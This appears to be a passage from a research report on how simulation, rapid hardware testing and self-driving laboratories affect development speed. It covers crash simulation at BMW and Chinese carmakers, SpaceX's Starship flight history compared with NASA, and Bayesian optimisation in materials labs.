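McKinsey's figures imply an end-to-end speedup of 1.7 to 2.1 times. According to Space Daily, the consultancy Bain gives longer times for both groups, 24 to 30 months against 48 to 54, but the ratio is again about two. In August 2026, Chinese carmakers still usually took around two years to develop a car. NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks* reports an industry estimate that AI could make 18 months the standard.

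The choice of start event affects reported development times as much for cars as for lithography scanners. In the late 1990s, several Japanese projects took about 20 months from design approval to sale. That sounds faster than Chinese carmakers' development times today, but it excludes all the concept and styling work. The 2004 survey is also hard to reconcile with the recent figures. Either older carmakers have slowed down since then, or the executives surveyed were counting a narrower part of development.

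### How a crash simulation works

Engineers begin with the digital drawings of a car's parts and divide each part into a mesh of small elements, mostly patches of sheet metal a few millimetres across. They give every element a material model, which describes how strongly it resists stretching, when it bends permanently and when it tears. Each material needs its own model because, as a General Motors engineer explained in TechRadar's *How computer modelling could save your life*, a carbon-fibre bonnet deforms differently from a steel one.

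Next, the engineers choose the crash conditions. *Virtual product development with an SDM system* (2023), which demonstrates the procedure on models of LEGO cars, varies the speed, the angle of impact and how much of the car's front overlaps the barrier. The software calculates the forces at the corners of each element, divides them by mass to get accelerations, and moves the corners slightly. It then repeats the calculation with the new shape.

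Each time step in a crash simulation has to be shorter than the time sound needs to cross the smallest element. Sound travels through steel at about 5 kilometres per second, so a 5-millimetre element allows steps of about a microsecond, and a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes around 100,000 steps. Halving the element size in sheet metal quadruples the number of elements and doubles the number of steps, so the simulation needs eight times as much computation. Carmakers have used much of their extra computing power to make models more detailed. In Mobility Engineering's *The Next Wave of Crash Simulation*, a GM manager said that a typical model had grown from about a million elements to between three and five million in 10 to 12 years, while a run still took a night.

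Finally, engineers crash a real car and compare its deformation, its deceleration and the forces on its dummies with the model's predictions. Where the results differ, they correct the model before using it on the next design.

Simulation can make a single development step much faster. In 1994 the small carmaker US Electricar needed a battery tray that would survive a crash. Its engineers tried five designs on a computer before testing one physically, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer*. The work took two weeks and cost about $25,000, instead of six months and hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is about 13 times faster, but for only one part of one car. BMW now runs thousands of virtual crashes every week, according to BMW Group (2026).

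### Why the predictions are accurate

A new car usually resembles the one before it. The body is still mostly welded sheet metal, the barriers and dummies are standard, and the maker has often crashed dozens of similar cars. Engineers can therefore check their simulations against tests that closely resemble the crash they want to predict. A crash also lasts only a fraction of a second, so they can observe the whole event and repeat it. The T-7A's designers had much less evidence to use when they predicted how an unfamiliar aircraft would behave at high angles of attack.

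BMW relied on this accuracy when it developed the 6 Series Gran Coupé, a four-door version of an existing coupé, without crash prototypes. The company skipped the temporary tooling normally used to make prototype parts and went straight to the hardened tools for series production. If the simulation had been wrong, BMW might have had to remake expensive tools. Dassault Systèmes (2020) reports that crash tests of early production cars closely matched the predictions. Although this case study advertises Dassault's own simulation software, it is still good evidence that a validated model can remove a whole prototype stage, at least for a car so close to its predecessor.

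Official acceptance took much longer than technical progress. According to Norris, writing for the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, BMW's crash simulations were accurate enough to replace physical tests by 2000. In *Hybrid homologation of the future* (February 2026), BMW Group announced that it was the first carmaker in Germany to replace some of the physical crash tests needed for official approval with simulations.

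### Simulation without faster development

In the late 1990s, BMW wanted its teams to do more work in parallel, and virtual cars let them test a design while others were still drawing it. To benefit from simulation, the company had to reorganise how its groups worked together and break habits that had served it well, as Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School recounts in *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* (MIT Sloan Management Review). The main advantage of simulation was that engineers could try more designs and drop bad ones before BMW had spent much on them.

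Across the industry, better software did not bring faster development. Thomke, who used data on 72 projects from the same research programme as Nobeoka and Fujimoto, reported that Western carmakers had more detailed crash models and more advanced design software than their Japanese competitors but fell further behind in development time in the late 1990s. Some Japanese firms ran crude crash simulations within months of starting a car's layout, while Western firms began simulating months later. Running a rough simulation while the design is still easy to change may save more time than running a precise one later.

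Simulation also did not reduce the number of physical prototypes. Nobeoka and Fujimoto found that the average per project rose from 83 in the early 1990s to 188 in the late 1990s, and they cite tougher safety and environmental rules as a cause. Without simulation the number might have risen further. Thomke's interviews suggest that engineers' distrust of the simulation results was another cause. When managers paid for more simulations, engineers built extra prototypes to check them. Some of this caution was justified, but Thomke thinks that in crashworthiness it wasted a lot of money.

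Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety describes a similar pattern in Keysight's *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing*, where simulation has saved some prototypes but the number of crash situations engineers must consider has also grown. In the terms used earlier for etching machines, much of the step speedup went into throughput.

Changes in organisation had a clearer effect on development time. US carmakers briefly overtook the Japanese in the early 1990s, and *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (Ellison, Clark and colleagues) attributes the Western improvement of those years to the use of suppliers, overlapping stages and project management. Nobeoka and Fujimoto quote a Japanese manager who found that engineers could catch most problems by covering the walls of a room with two-dimensional drawings and checking them seriously. But among the seven Japanese projects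 with data on design software, those that used more three-dimensional models seemed to need fewer engineering hours. Good software may help most in companies that already find problems early.

### How Chinese carmakers save time

McKinsey has estimated how many months each of the new carmakers' practices could save. It based the estimates on company announcements, outside data and expert interviews, so they are potential savings rather than measured ones.

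| Practice | Months saved |
| --- | --- |
| More simulation, automated tests and fewer prototypes | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately and updating it after sale | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Making moulds and dies sooner or more cheaply | 1–4 |
| Simpler product ranges and more shared parts | 1–3 |
| Faster decisions and better project tracking | 1–3 |

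Testing is the largest saving in the table. Taking ten months from a 45-month project gives a speedup of 1.29, close to the 1.25 that Frank Kendall guessed for digital engineering in weapons programmes. But the testing saving includes the effects of automation and dropped prototypes as well as simulation. McKinsey also puts the share of tests done virtually at 65% in China and 40% to 50% elsewhere, which seems a modest difference to explain a saving of nine months or more. The savings in the table total 18 to 35 months, while the gap between the two groups of carmakers is only about 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap.

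McKinsey's list leaves out working hours. Chery's chief engineer for international brands told Reuters that employees of Chinese carmakers often work six 12-hour days a week. If engineers' time were the only constraint, working 72 hours a week instead of 40 would cut a 45-month project to 25 months and explain almost the whole lead. The real effect must be smaller, because tired people work less well and longer working hours don't make a steel die faster to machine. Zeekr, a brand of the carmaker Geely, also passes work between China and Sweden to get up to 20 hours of engineering a day. AI engineers could provide similarly long hours without exhausting anyone.

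Overlapping the stages of development could also explain the whole lead. A Zeekr vice president estimated that the "old processes", in which departments wait their turn, would double or triple development time. Suppliers cited in AutoTechInsight's *The real meaning of China Speed* likewise credit coordination rather than haste. BYD, China's largest carmaker, itself makes 75% of the parts in its Seal saloon, compared with 35% for Volkswagen's ID.3. It is willing to change parts late in a project, and does not have to negotiate each change with an outside company.

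Reusing parts removes design work and makes simulation more reliable, because engineers have already tested the parts. The trade site Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that reuse often exceeds 70%. Geely uses AI to search 20 years of its designs for existing parts that would suit a new car. Updating software after sale, by contrast, moves some of the work past the end of the measured development time, so owners get the car sooner but the engineers may not finish any earlier.

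One of the fastest redesigns that Reuters describes depended on physical testing. In October 2023 Chery found that its Omoda 5, designed for smooth Chinese streets, needed new steering and suspension for European roads. Engineers and suppliers met at a proving ground, planned the changes over a weekend, and began shipping the revised car six weeks later. The engineer in charge estimated that a Western maker would have needed well over a year. Chery shortened testing and redesign mainly by getting the right people together quickly.

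Foreign carmakers that developed cars in China provide a rough check on the role of software. Renault developed its electric Twingo there in 21 months, and Volkswagen developed an electric SUV with the Chinese maker Xpeng in 24, according to NDTV. Both companies had access to good simulation software at home, so Chinese suppliers, partners and working methods probably account for much of the difference. But Volkswagen also used AI and virtual reality to validate its car digitally, so the comparison does not separate the effect of software from these other factors. None of these sources compares projects that differ only in their use of simulation, so the evidence cannot show how much of the twofold lead simulation caused.

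### Doubts about durability

Some of the time saved may come from skipping tests that simulation has not replaced. Toyota typically builds six prototype versions of a model and drives them for tens of thousands of miles. Toyota developed an electric saloon with BYD, and two Toyota employees told Reuters that the company's engineers were impressed by BYD's speed but worried about long-term reliability. The research firm J.D. Power found that electric and hybrid cars in China had significantly more reliability problems than conventional ones. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) attributes this partly to short development times and too little durability testing. New technology could also explain some of the problems.

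Defenders of the faster approach reply that many of the old tests were wasteful. Allen Han, a professor at Tongji University who has worked for Ford and two Chinese carmakers, says Chinese engineers regard the usual vetting as a pursuit of "excessive quality". A former Volkswagen supplier told Reuters that changing the colour of the trees on a navigation screen required 75,000 kilometres of road tests, 25,000 for each of three markets. The chairman of the Voyah brand argues that developing a car quickly is simply a sign of efficiency if the car has passed every required test. Chinese models have also won top ratings from the European crash-tester Euro NCAP, whose director of strategic development called their quality "better than others", although crash ratings are weak evidence of how a car wears.

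Chinese carmakers disagree about how quickly to develop cars. A Chery vice president wrote in August 2026 that the industry must not shorten some development timelines, while Geely's chairman said in June that no one in the race could really be asked to slow down.

In January 2026 China's industry ministry sided with the critics by making reliability tests compulsory before launch, citing the risks of compressed development (Caixin, 2026, *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches*). Electric and hybrid cars would have to complete at least 15,000 kilometres from 2027. By August the government was proposing to double the distance to 30,000 kilometres, the same as for petrol cars (Cao, 2026, *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control*). At 500 kilometres a day, the extra distance would take one car a month, so the rule would reduce the fastest makers' lead only slightly.

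The proposed test would also miss faults that appear later. In July 2026 inspectors visited the carmaker Aion days after reports that batteries in some of its cars were failing at 150,000 kilometres, five times the test distance. Aion is repairing or replacing the batteries free of charge. In mid-2025 the average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China was 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands, so nobody will know for some years how well the fast-developed cars last.

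## Building and testing hardware in quick succession at SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk founded in 2002, relies on frequent physical tests, whereas BMW came to rely on accurate simulation. Its engineers build an early version of a vehicle cheaply, fly it before they have settled the design, accept that they may lose it, and fly a changed version a few months later. Each loop of testing and redesign is shorter, but they go through more of them. SpaceX had nearly two-thirds of the world's commercial launch market by 2018, so the method can clearly produce a good rocket, but it is harder to establish whether it produces one sooner.

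### Flying before the design is settled

SpaceX treats early flights as experiments, whereas a more traditional space programme analyses and reviews a design until its managers are confident the first flight will succeed. In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Atif Ansar and Bent Flyvbjerg distinguish SpaceX's approach from ordinary trial and error, because the engineers deliberately vary the conditions to learn how they affect the result. They describe the company's history as a staircase of such tests. SpaceX had to find out whether it could build an engine and fire it without an explosion, then whether the engine could lift a rocket, and later whether it could land a used rocket or carry people.

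In some of these experiments, SpaceX practised landing the boosters, or first stages, of its Falcon 9 rocket after they had launched customers' payloads, so a crash did the customer no harm. It first landed a booster in December 2015 and made its 100th landing in 2021.

SpaceX also built test vehicles for Starship, its much larger new rocket. Starship consists of a booster and an upper stage called the ship, and SpaceX wants to reuse both by flying them back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch them. Testing began in 2019 with Starhopper, a simple vehicle that made its first two hops tethered to the ground. By 2021 SpaceX had run eleven flight tests of upper-stage prototypes, progressing from short hops to flights of about 10 kilometres with attempted landings. In May 2021 a full-sized prototype flew and landed successfully. None of these vehicles had a booster or came near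 orbit.

### Starship's first fifteen flights

The complete rocket first flew on 20 April 2023. Several engines shut down, the rocket lost its steering and began to spin, and its self-destruct system took 40 seconds to break it up. The launch also badly damaged the pad and nearby fuel tanks. SpaceX called the flight a success because its main goal had been to clear the pad.

For the second flight, on 18 November, SpaceX added a system that floods the pad with water. It also introduced hot staging, in which the ship lights its engines before it separates from the booster. This time all 33 booster engines fired for their full duration and the stages separated. SpaceX then lost the booster as it turned back, and a fire on the ship cut communications, so the ship's automatic safety system destroyed it.

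On the third flight, in March 2024, the ship finished its main engine burn but rolled out of control as it re-entered the atmosphere. Only three of the booster's engines lit for landing, and SpaceX lost it about 400 metres above the sea. On the fourth flight, in June, both stages came down under control, and SpaceX rehearsed a catch by aiming the booster at an imaginary tower in the Gulf of Mexico. The real tower caught a booster on the fifth flight, on 13 October 2024, less than 18 months after the rocket spun out of control on its first flight.

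Progress was less steady after SpaceX redesigned the ship. The redesign brought new faults, and three flights in a row failed even though SpaceX was flying often. The new version first flew in January 2025 and leaked more propellant than its systems could handle. In March several of the next ship's engines shut down, and in May another leak sent a third ship out of control. SpaceX then lost a ship in a ground test, which delayed the following flight by about two months. It had planned to release dummy satellites in January but first did so on 26 August, more than seven months later.

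A further redesign and a new launch pad led to a seven-month gap before the twelfth flight in May 2026. On 28 September 2026 Starship reached orbit for the first time and released 26 working satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. The next flight lasted 22.5 hours and ended on 14 November, when the tower caught a ship for the first time (Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026)). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but lost it (Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Starship Achieves Historic Midair Catch Despite Booster Explosion* (2026)).

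Several flights included experiments. Before the sixth and eleventh, for example, engineers removed heat-shield tiles to see how the ship would perform without them. Such tests need a vehicle that the company can risk damaging.

The fourteen gaps between these flights averaged 93 days, which is very fast for a rocket of this size, and totalled about 43 months. A slower team that took eight months per loop could have kept pace if it needed only five loops, about a third as many, since those would have taken 40 months. Nobody knows how many loops a more cautious Starship programme would have needed.

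### The comparison with NASA

In Ansar and Flyvbjerg's sample of 203 space missions, SpaceX projects took an average of 49.2 months to reach their first successful launch, and NASA's took 82.3. The sample includes 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 and 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. If the two groups did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 samples.

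The statistical test cannot show what caused the gap. NASA's missions include planetary probes such as Mars Observer, which took 17 years to plan and develop and then lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. SpaceX's projects are mostly rockets, capsules and upgrades to them. The SpaceX projects also share a founder, a workforce and several engines, so they are closer to one case than to 22 independent ones. Ansar and Flyvbjerg call their research design exploratory.

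Measuring development time to the first successful launch may also make SpaceX look faster than it was. Acquisition Talk includes Starship in the comparison, but by the end of 2021 Starship had flown only as an upper-stage prototype. If the landing of May 2021 counted as its first successful launch, the measured period ended more than five years before the rocket put a working satellite into orbit. The T-7A's figure of 36 months has the same weakness because it covers only the time to first flight.

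Comparing a single major component avoids some of these problems. SpaceX built its first Merlin engine within three years, while earlier rocket engines had taken at least seven, a speedup of about 2.3. SpaceX's average time per project has also fallen towards two years as its designs have stabilised, which is consistent with later projects reusing more of earlier ones, as the fast Chinese carmakers do.

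NASA's Apollo program is evidence that money and political priority can also shorten development, without SpaceX's methods. Apollo landed people on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal, with new rockets and spacecraft. NASA's annual budget peaked at more than $40 billion in 2020 dollars during that effort, and Ansar and Flyvbjerg stress that such spending could not last.

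SpaceX's schedule forecasts are not clearly more reliable than NASA's. All the SpaceX projects with usable schedules ran late, by an average of 39.8%, so a project promised in three years would take about four. Nine in ten NASA missions ran late, and the average overrun was 57.2%, but with only 15 SpaceX projects the difference is not statistically significant. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think Musk deliberately sets optimistic dates to motivate staff and attract customers and investors.

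SpaceX's projects exceeded their expected cost by 1.1% on average, and NASA's by 90%. The comparison is somewhat biased because it measures SpaceX against its contract bids and NASA against earlier internal estimates, but the gap is too large for the bias to explain all of it.

### Lower costs without a measured time saving

People often cite a second set of figures as evidence of SpaceX's efficiency. In *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, Zapata quotes a 2010 report in which NASA verified that SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9 and $90 million on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1. NASA also used a cost model to estimate what Falcon 9 should have cost. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the original estimates and two revised ones, which analysts produced after visiting SpaceX.

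| NASA estimate | Assumed approach | Cost in 2010 dollars | Multiple of $390 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Traditional NASA development | $3,977 million | 10.2 |
| Original | More commercial development | $1,695 million | 4.3 |
| Revised | Cost-plus contract | $1,383 million | 3.5 |
| Revised | Fixed-price contract | $443 million | 1.1 |

Under a cost-plus contract the government pays the company's costs plus a fee, while under a fixed-price contract the company bears any overrun. The numbers fall from the first row to the third partly because the analysts learned that Falcon 9 used more off-the-shelf hardware and more of Falcon 1's design than they had assumed, and because they corrected the weights of some parts.

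The estimate in the last row almost matches what SpaceX spent, but it is weak evidence of why SpaceX spent so little. The analysts assumed no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management, and they left out contingency funds and the contractor's fee. They also chose these inputs after they knew the actual cost. NASA had written in 2010 that it was difficult to determine exactly why the cost was so low, and it did not analyze the difference in detail.

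None of these estimates measures development time. NASA describes them as independent of schedule, so the model's figure would be the same if Falcon 9 had taken twice as long to develop. Cheaper projects may often be quicker, because salaries add to the cost every month, but a tenfold cost saving does not imply a tenfold speedup.

SpaceX attributed its low costs to having a small workforce, few layers of management and little infrastructure, and to doing most of the work itself. It estimated that a dollar's worth of work costs three to five dollars when subcontracted, because of overheads and profit. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) adds that most of the work took place in one large facility, that Falcon 9's booster uses nine identical engines, and that young engineers worked a lot of unpaid overtime. Some of these practices probably saved time too, as making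 parts in-house and working long hours seem to have done at Chinese carmakers.

### Announced and actual dates

Falcon Heavy shows that reusing a proven design does not guarantee quick development. The rocket is effectively three Falcon 9s joined together, but it took about seven years to develop, from about 2011 to its first flight in February 2018. That is almost three years longer than SpaceX's average. NASA's Space Launch System, a larger heavy rocket, also began development in 2011 and had not flown by the end of 2021. On those dates, Falcon Heavy was developed at least about 1.5 times as fast, close to the average ratio of 1.67.

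Starship has missed several of its targets by much more than 40%. In November 2024 Kathy Lueders, its launch site manager, said SpaceX hoped to catch a ship within six months and launch up to 25 times in 2025. Moneywise reported a later, more modest target from the company's share-sale filing, which was to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026. SpaceX met that target.

| Starship milestone | Target | Actual date, or plan as of late 2026 |
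| --- | --- | --- |
| First catch of a ship | By about May 2025 | 14 November 2026 |
| Launches in 2025 | Up to 25 | 5 |
| First working payload in orbit | Second half of 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| First crewed Moon landing under NASA's Artemis programme | 2024 | 2028 |

The catch took 24 months instead of six. The Moon landing is a less fair test of SpaceX because it also depends on NASA's rocket and capsule. But NASA's inspector general found in March 2026 that the Starship lander itself had slipped by at least two years since NASA selected it in 2021 (RTTNews' *NASA Raises Concerns Over SpaceX's Lunar Landing Timeline* (2026)). SpaceX would have missed the June 2027 landing date even if NASA had not moved it, and the audit did not settle whether the lander can be ready for 2028 (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX’s Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026)).

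The audit found that SpaceX's contract had grown by only $253 million, or 6%, since 2021, according to isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. The lander therefore repeats the pattern in Ansar and Flyvbjerg's data, with costs close to the contract but a late schedule.

NASA has since added a step before the landing. Artemis III, once meant to land on the Moon, will instead test docking with the commercial landers in mid-2027 (Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026)). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that NASA still aims to land in 2028 but will wait for test results before choosing between SpaceX's lander and Blue Origin's.

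### Early flights and finished rockets

Starship's prototypes flew early, but the programme took more than seven years to get from its first hops in 2019 to putting working satellites in orbit. About three and a half of those years came after the complete rocket's first flight.

SpaceX gains time by putting a rocket into service before it is finished. It earned money from Falcon 9 while upgrading the rocket in 2013, 2015 and 2018, and made it reusable along the way. In 2025, 157 of SpaceX's 165 launches used boosters that had flown before, according to the Miami Herald. Starship seems to be following the same path. Its first working payload was 26 satellites, although SpaceX's filing puts its capacity at up to 60, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Early service shortens the development cycle in the sense that customers get something useful sooner.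 It works best when a limited version is worth having and the customer accepts the risk of using it. SpaceX was its own customer on Starship's first two orbital missions.

The high launch rate is a gain in throughput, though it also gives engineers more data for each upgrade.

I estimate from these dates that the end-to-end speedup is roughly 1.5 to 2 times for projects that build on existing designs. I can't calculate a speedup for an ambitious new vehicle such as Starship because there is no comparable project.

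### What the method needs

The method needs test articles that the company can afford to lose, even if they are expensive. SpaceX had invested more than $15 billion in Starship by the time of its filing, and The Standard reports that all $3 billion it spent on space research and development in 2025 went to the programme. That is $600 million for each of the year's five flights, though much of the money presumably paid for factories, launch pads and engine development rather than the lost vehicles. A toolmaker with similar means might sacrifice a few etching machines, but would hesitate to wreck a lithography scanner that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes months to assemble.

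SpaceX must also be able to rebuild quickly. Losing a rocket delays the programme little if the next one is nearly ready, but damage to shared equipment can stop the whole programme. The longest gap between early Starship flights was seven months, after a flight that damaged the launch pad. On the sixth flight, damage to the launch tower during lift-off forced the booster to land in the sea.

Making parts in-house helps SpaceX rebuild hardware because it controls both the design and the production queue. This condition carries over to crewed flight more easily than the others. SpaceX used the same kind of organisation to develop both the cargo and crew versions of its Dragon capsule.

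Building and testing in quick succession requires tests that reveal faults quickly. Starship's first flight lasted four minutes, and its second and seventh lasted about eight, so engineers had data on each failure almost at once. As the rocket improves, the remaining questions take longer to answer. Catching the ship after a day in space required a flight of 22.5 hours. A lunar lander must also take on fuel from other Starships in two different orbits, and nobody yet knows how many refuelling flights it will need (Dinner, 2026, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*). Testing that whole sequence once will require many successful launches. Crewed flight adds equipment such as life support, which has to work for days or weeks.

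Finally, the company must be allowed to fail in tests. Even without a crew, SpaceX does not decide this alone, because it needs a government licence for each launch and re-entry. With a crew on board, nobody will accept the loss of the vehicle as a useful result. NASA must certify that a spacecraft is safe for its astronauts, and it needs evidence about the design they will fly. Frequent changes make certification harder, because each one can make earlier tests less relevant.

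Dragon's history fits this account. Zapata dates NASA's commercial cargo programme from 2005 and its crew programme from 2010. Dragon first carried cargo to the International Space Station in May 2012, about seven years into the cargo programme. It first carried astronauts in May 2020, about ten years into the crew programme, even though SpaceX started that work with a rocket and a cargo capsule already well advanced. These dates suggest that SpaceX lost much of its usual speed when it could no longer learn by losing vehicles, although they do not separate the effect of certification from that of funding gaps or technical trouble.

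The Starship lander has raised similar problems. *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a dispute over NASA's requirement that astronauts be able to control the lander manually. More test flights might inform the dispute, but NASA and SpaceX have to settle it. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the inspector general also criticised NASA for planning uncrewed demonstrations that do not follow the principle of "test like you fly", which means testing with the same equipment and conditions as the real mission. A stripped-down demonstration is a sensible way to learn quickly, but it gives weaker evidence that the finished lander will keep people alive.

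### The role of AI and the choice of SpaceX

AI is not among the reasons SpaceX gave NASA for its low costs, or among those Jones lists, although Jones does mention automated manufacturing equipment. Ansar and Flyvbjerg credit SpaceX's habit of building on shared designs. Falcon 9, Dragon and Falcon Heavy all flew before AI systems could do much engineering. SpaceX may well use AI heavily on Starship now, but an organisation of human engineers established its record of speed. AI could strengthen the method by diagnosing failures faster and redesigning parts overnight. Flights have averaged 93 days apart, though, so building, repairing and preparing hardware probably takes up much of each cycle.

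There is also selection bias, because people study SpaceX for its success. Its survival was in doubt as late as 2009, and if it had gone bankrupt, people might now cite its early explosions as a warning against flying unfinished rockets. NASA's cargo programme also funded Rocketplane Kistler under the same commercial approach, and that company never got past the early stage of funding. A fair estimate of what rapid hardware testing achieves would include every firm that tried it, but the NASA comparison includes only SpaceX.

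## Automating experiments in materials laboratories

SpaceX flies Starship about once every three months and can lose a rocket on each flight. A chemist looking for a new battery material can mix some powders, heat them, measure the result and try again, often within a day or two and at much lower cost. In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out the experiments, which can shorten each cycle, and software chooses them, which can reduce the number of cycles. If AI can speed up physical experiments in any field, it should be able to do so in this one. However, getting a new material from the laboratory into a product usually takes much longer than finding it.

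### How the software chooses an experiment

Scientists first decide what to improve, such as the conductivity of a thin film, and which settings the robots may change, such as temperature and composition. The robots make and measure a few initial samples. The software fits a statistical model to the results and predicts the outcome for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It scores each option using a selection rule, and the robots make and measure the highest-scoring sample. The software then updates the model with the new result and chooses the next sample.

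Most self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. Its model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its predictions are more certain near past measurements.

In an invented example, a laboratory has heated films to 300°C and 400°C and measured conductivities of 50 and 70 in some unit. The model predicts the conductivity of films heated to three other temperatures.

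| Temperature | Predicted conductivity | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations | Expected improvement on 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 390°C | 69 | 2 | 73 | 0.4 |
| 450°C | 66 | 8 | 82 | 1.6 |
| 550°C | 50 | 15 | 80 | 0.6 |

The highest prediction is for 390°C, but a film made there will almost certainly be about as good as the one the laboratory already has. A common selection rule therefore adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Another rule calculates the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new film would beat 70, counting any worse film as zero. Both rules choose 450°C, even though the predicted conductivity there is slightly below the current best. If the film has a conductivity of 78, the model's predictions for nearby temperatures rise, and the next experiment might be at 480°C. If the result is 55, the laboratory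 has lost one experiment, but its researchers know to look elsewhere.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers measure the benefit by comparing the algorithm with a reference method, such as choosing settings at random. The acceleration factor (AF) compares the number of experiments, n, that each method needs to reach the same target. The enhancement factor (EF) compares the best results, y, that the two methods have found after the same number of experiments:

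AF = n(reference) / n(algorithm)

EF = y(algorithm) / y(reference)

If random search needs 60 experiments to find a film with a conductivity of 80 and the algorithm needs 10, the AF is 6. If the best film from random search after 10 experiments has a conductivity of 64, the EF at that point is 80/64, or 1.25.

The enhancement factor (EF) depends heavily on the problem. When the reference is random search, the EF cannot exceed the ratio of the best possible result to the median one. If the best film is only 20% better than the median film, even a perfect algorithm has an EF of at most 1.2. The acceleration factor (AF) has no such limit, but it depends on the target. In one study of tough structures, the AF was 18 when the target was the best result from an evenly spaced grid of designs, and 56 when the target was the best result the algorithm found in the available time.

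Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough survey of these figures in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. They found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% tested performance against a reference. They analysed 63 such comparisons from 42 studies. The median acceleration factor (AF) was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100.

Only seven of the 33 AFs they list come from new physical experiments with both methods. In 19 cases, researchers replayed the search on a table of old results, and in the other seven they used a computer model. Replaying requires no new experiments, but the algorithm can choose only samples that someone has already made. Replaying does not seem to have inflated the median, though, since the seven physical comparisons have a median of 18.

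The AF tends to rise with the number of variables, because simple search methods cover large spaces badly. Trying ten values of one variable takes ten experiments, but trying every combination of ten values for four variables takes 10,000. The trend is loose, however, with the AF against random search ranging from 2 to 100 among problems with four variables.

The EF usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables. After that, random search gradually catches up, because the order of the experiments matters less once they cover most of the space. In most of the studies the EF was between 1 and 2. One study reported 23, but it compared the number of good catalysts found instead of the quality of the best one. Adesiji and colleagues also ran simulated searches, in which the algorithm needed more experiments when the best settings lay in a narrow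 peak or the measurements were noisy.

### Random search and skilled chemists

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling. Their median mixes several reference methods, however, and sorting the 33 acceleration factors by reference method gives different results. A factor of 6 against random search also does not mean that a laboratory works six times as fast as a chemist, because chemists do not choose experiments at random.

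| Reference method | Number of AFs | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Evenly spread samples | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm or version | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| Human choices | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The two comparisons with humans are too few to support a general estimate. In one, people needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a simulated synthesis, and Bayesian optimisation needed ten. That problem had only one variable, and an algorithm should help least on problems that simple. In the other, on battery electrolytes, random search apparently did slightly better than a human. The same study reports an acceleration factor (AF) of 6 for its algorithm against random search. If both comparisons used the same target, the algorithm was nearly eight times as efficient as the human.

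In one contest, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each looked for the reaction conditions with the highest yield, using a table of existing results. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the table, which none of the chemists did. An algorithm could therefore help a lot when a company wants the last few per cent of yield, but it may not help a chemist who needs a decent yield quickly.

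Published AFs can also leave out preparatory experiments. One laboratory making light-emitting nanocrystals has a listed AF of 37.5. It first ran 150 evenly spread experiments, and its algorithm then beat the best of them within four rounds. Dividing 150 by 4 gives 37.5, but the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments, so the whole search took at least 154. Adesiji and colleagues warn that comparisons often also leave out the experiments needed to set up the laboratory and choose the range of settings.

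An AF measures the reduction in the number of experiments, which may differ from the reduction in time. Suppose a chemist needs 20 experiments and an algorithm needs 10. If robots also run each of the algorithm's experiments three times as fast, its search takes a sixth as long as the chemist's. But if the chemist can heat ten samples at once, while the algorithm needs each result before choosing the next sample, the chemist needs two rounds of heating and the algorithm needs ten. Algorithms can also choose samples in batches, but they then make some choices with less information.

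### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the best-known test of a self-driving laboratory, partly because other chemists disputed what it had made. It tried to make compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable and for which its software had no existing recipe.

In the laboratory described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), a model trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes for each target compound by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposes a heating temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays in its own pattern, and machine-learning models use the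 pattern to estimate which compounds the sample contains.

If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software tries other ingredients. It uses calculated reaction energies and a growing record of which pairs of compounds react, and what they form, to avoid intermediate products that leave too little energy to drive the last step. It can also skip recipes that would lead to an intermediate already in the record, which reduced the number of possible recipes by up to 80% for some targets.

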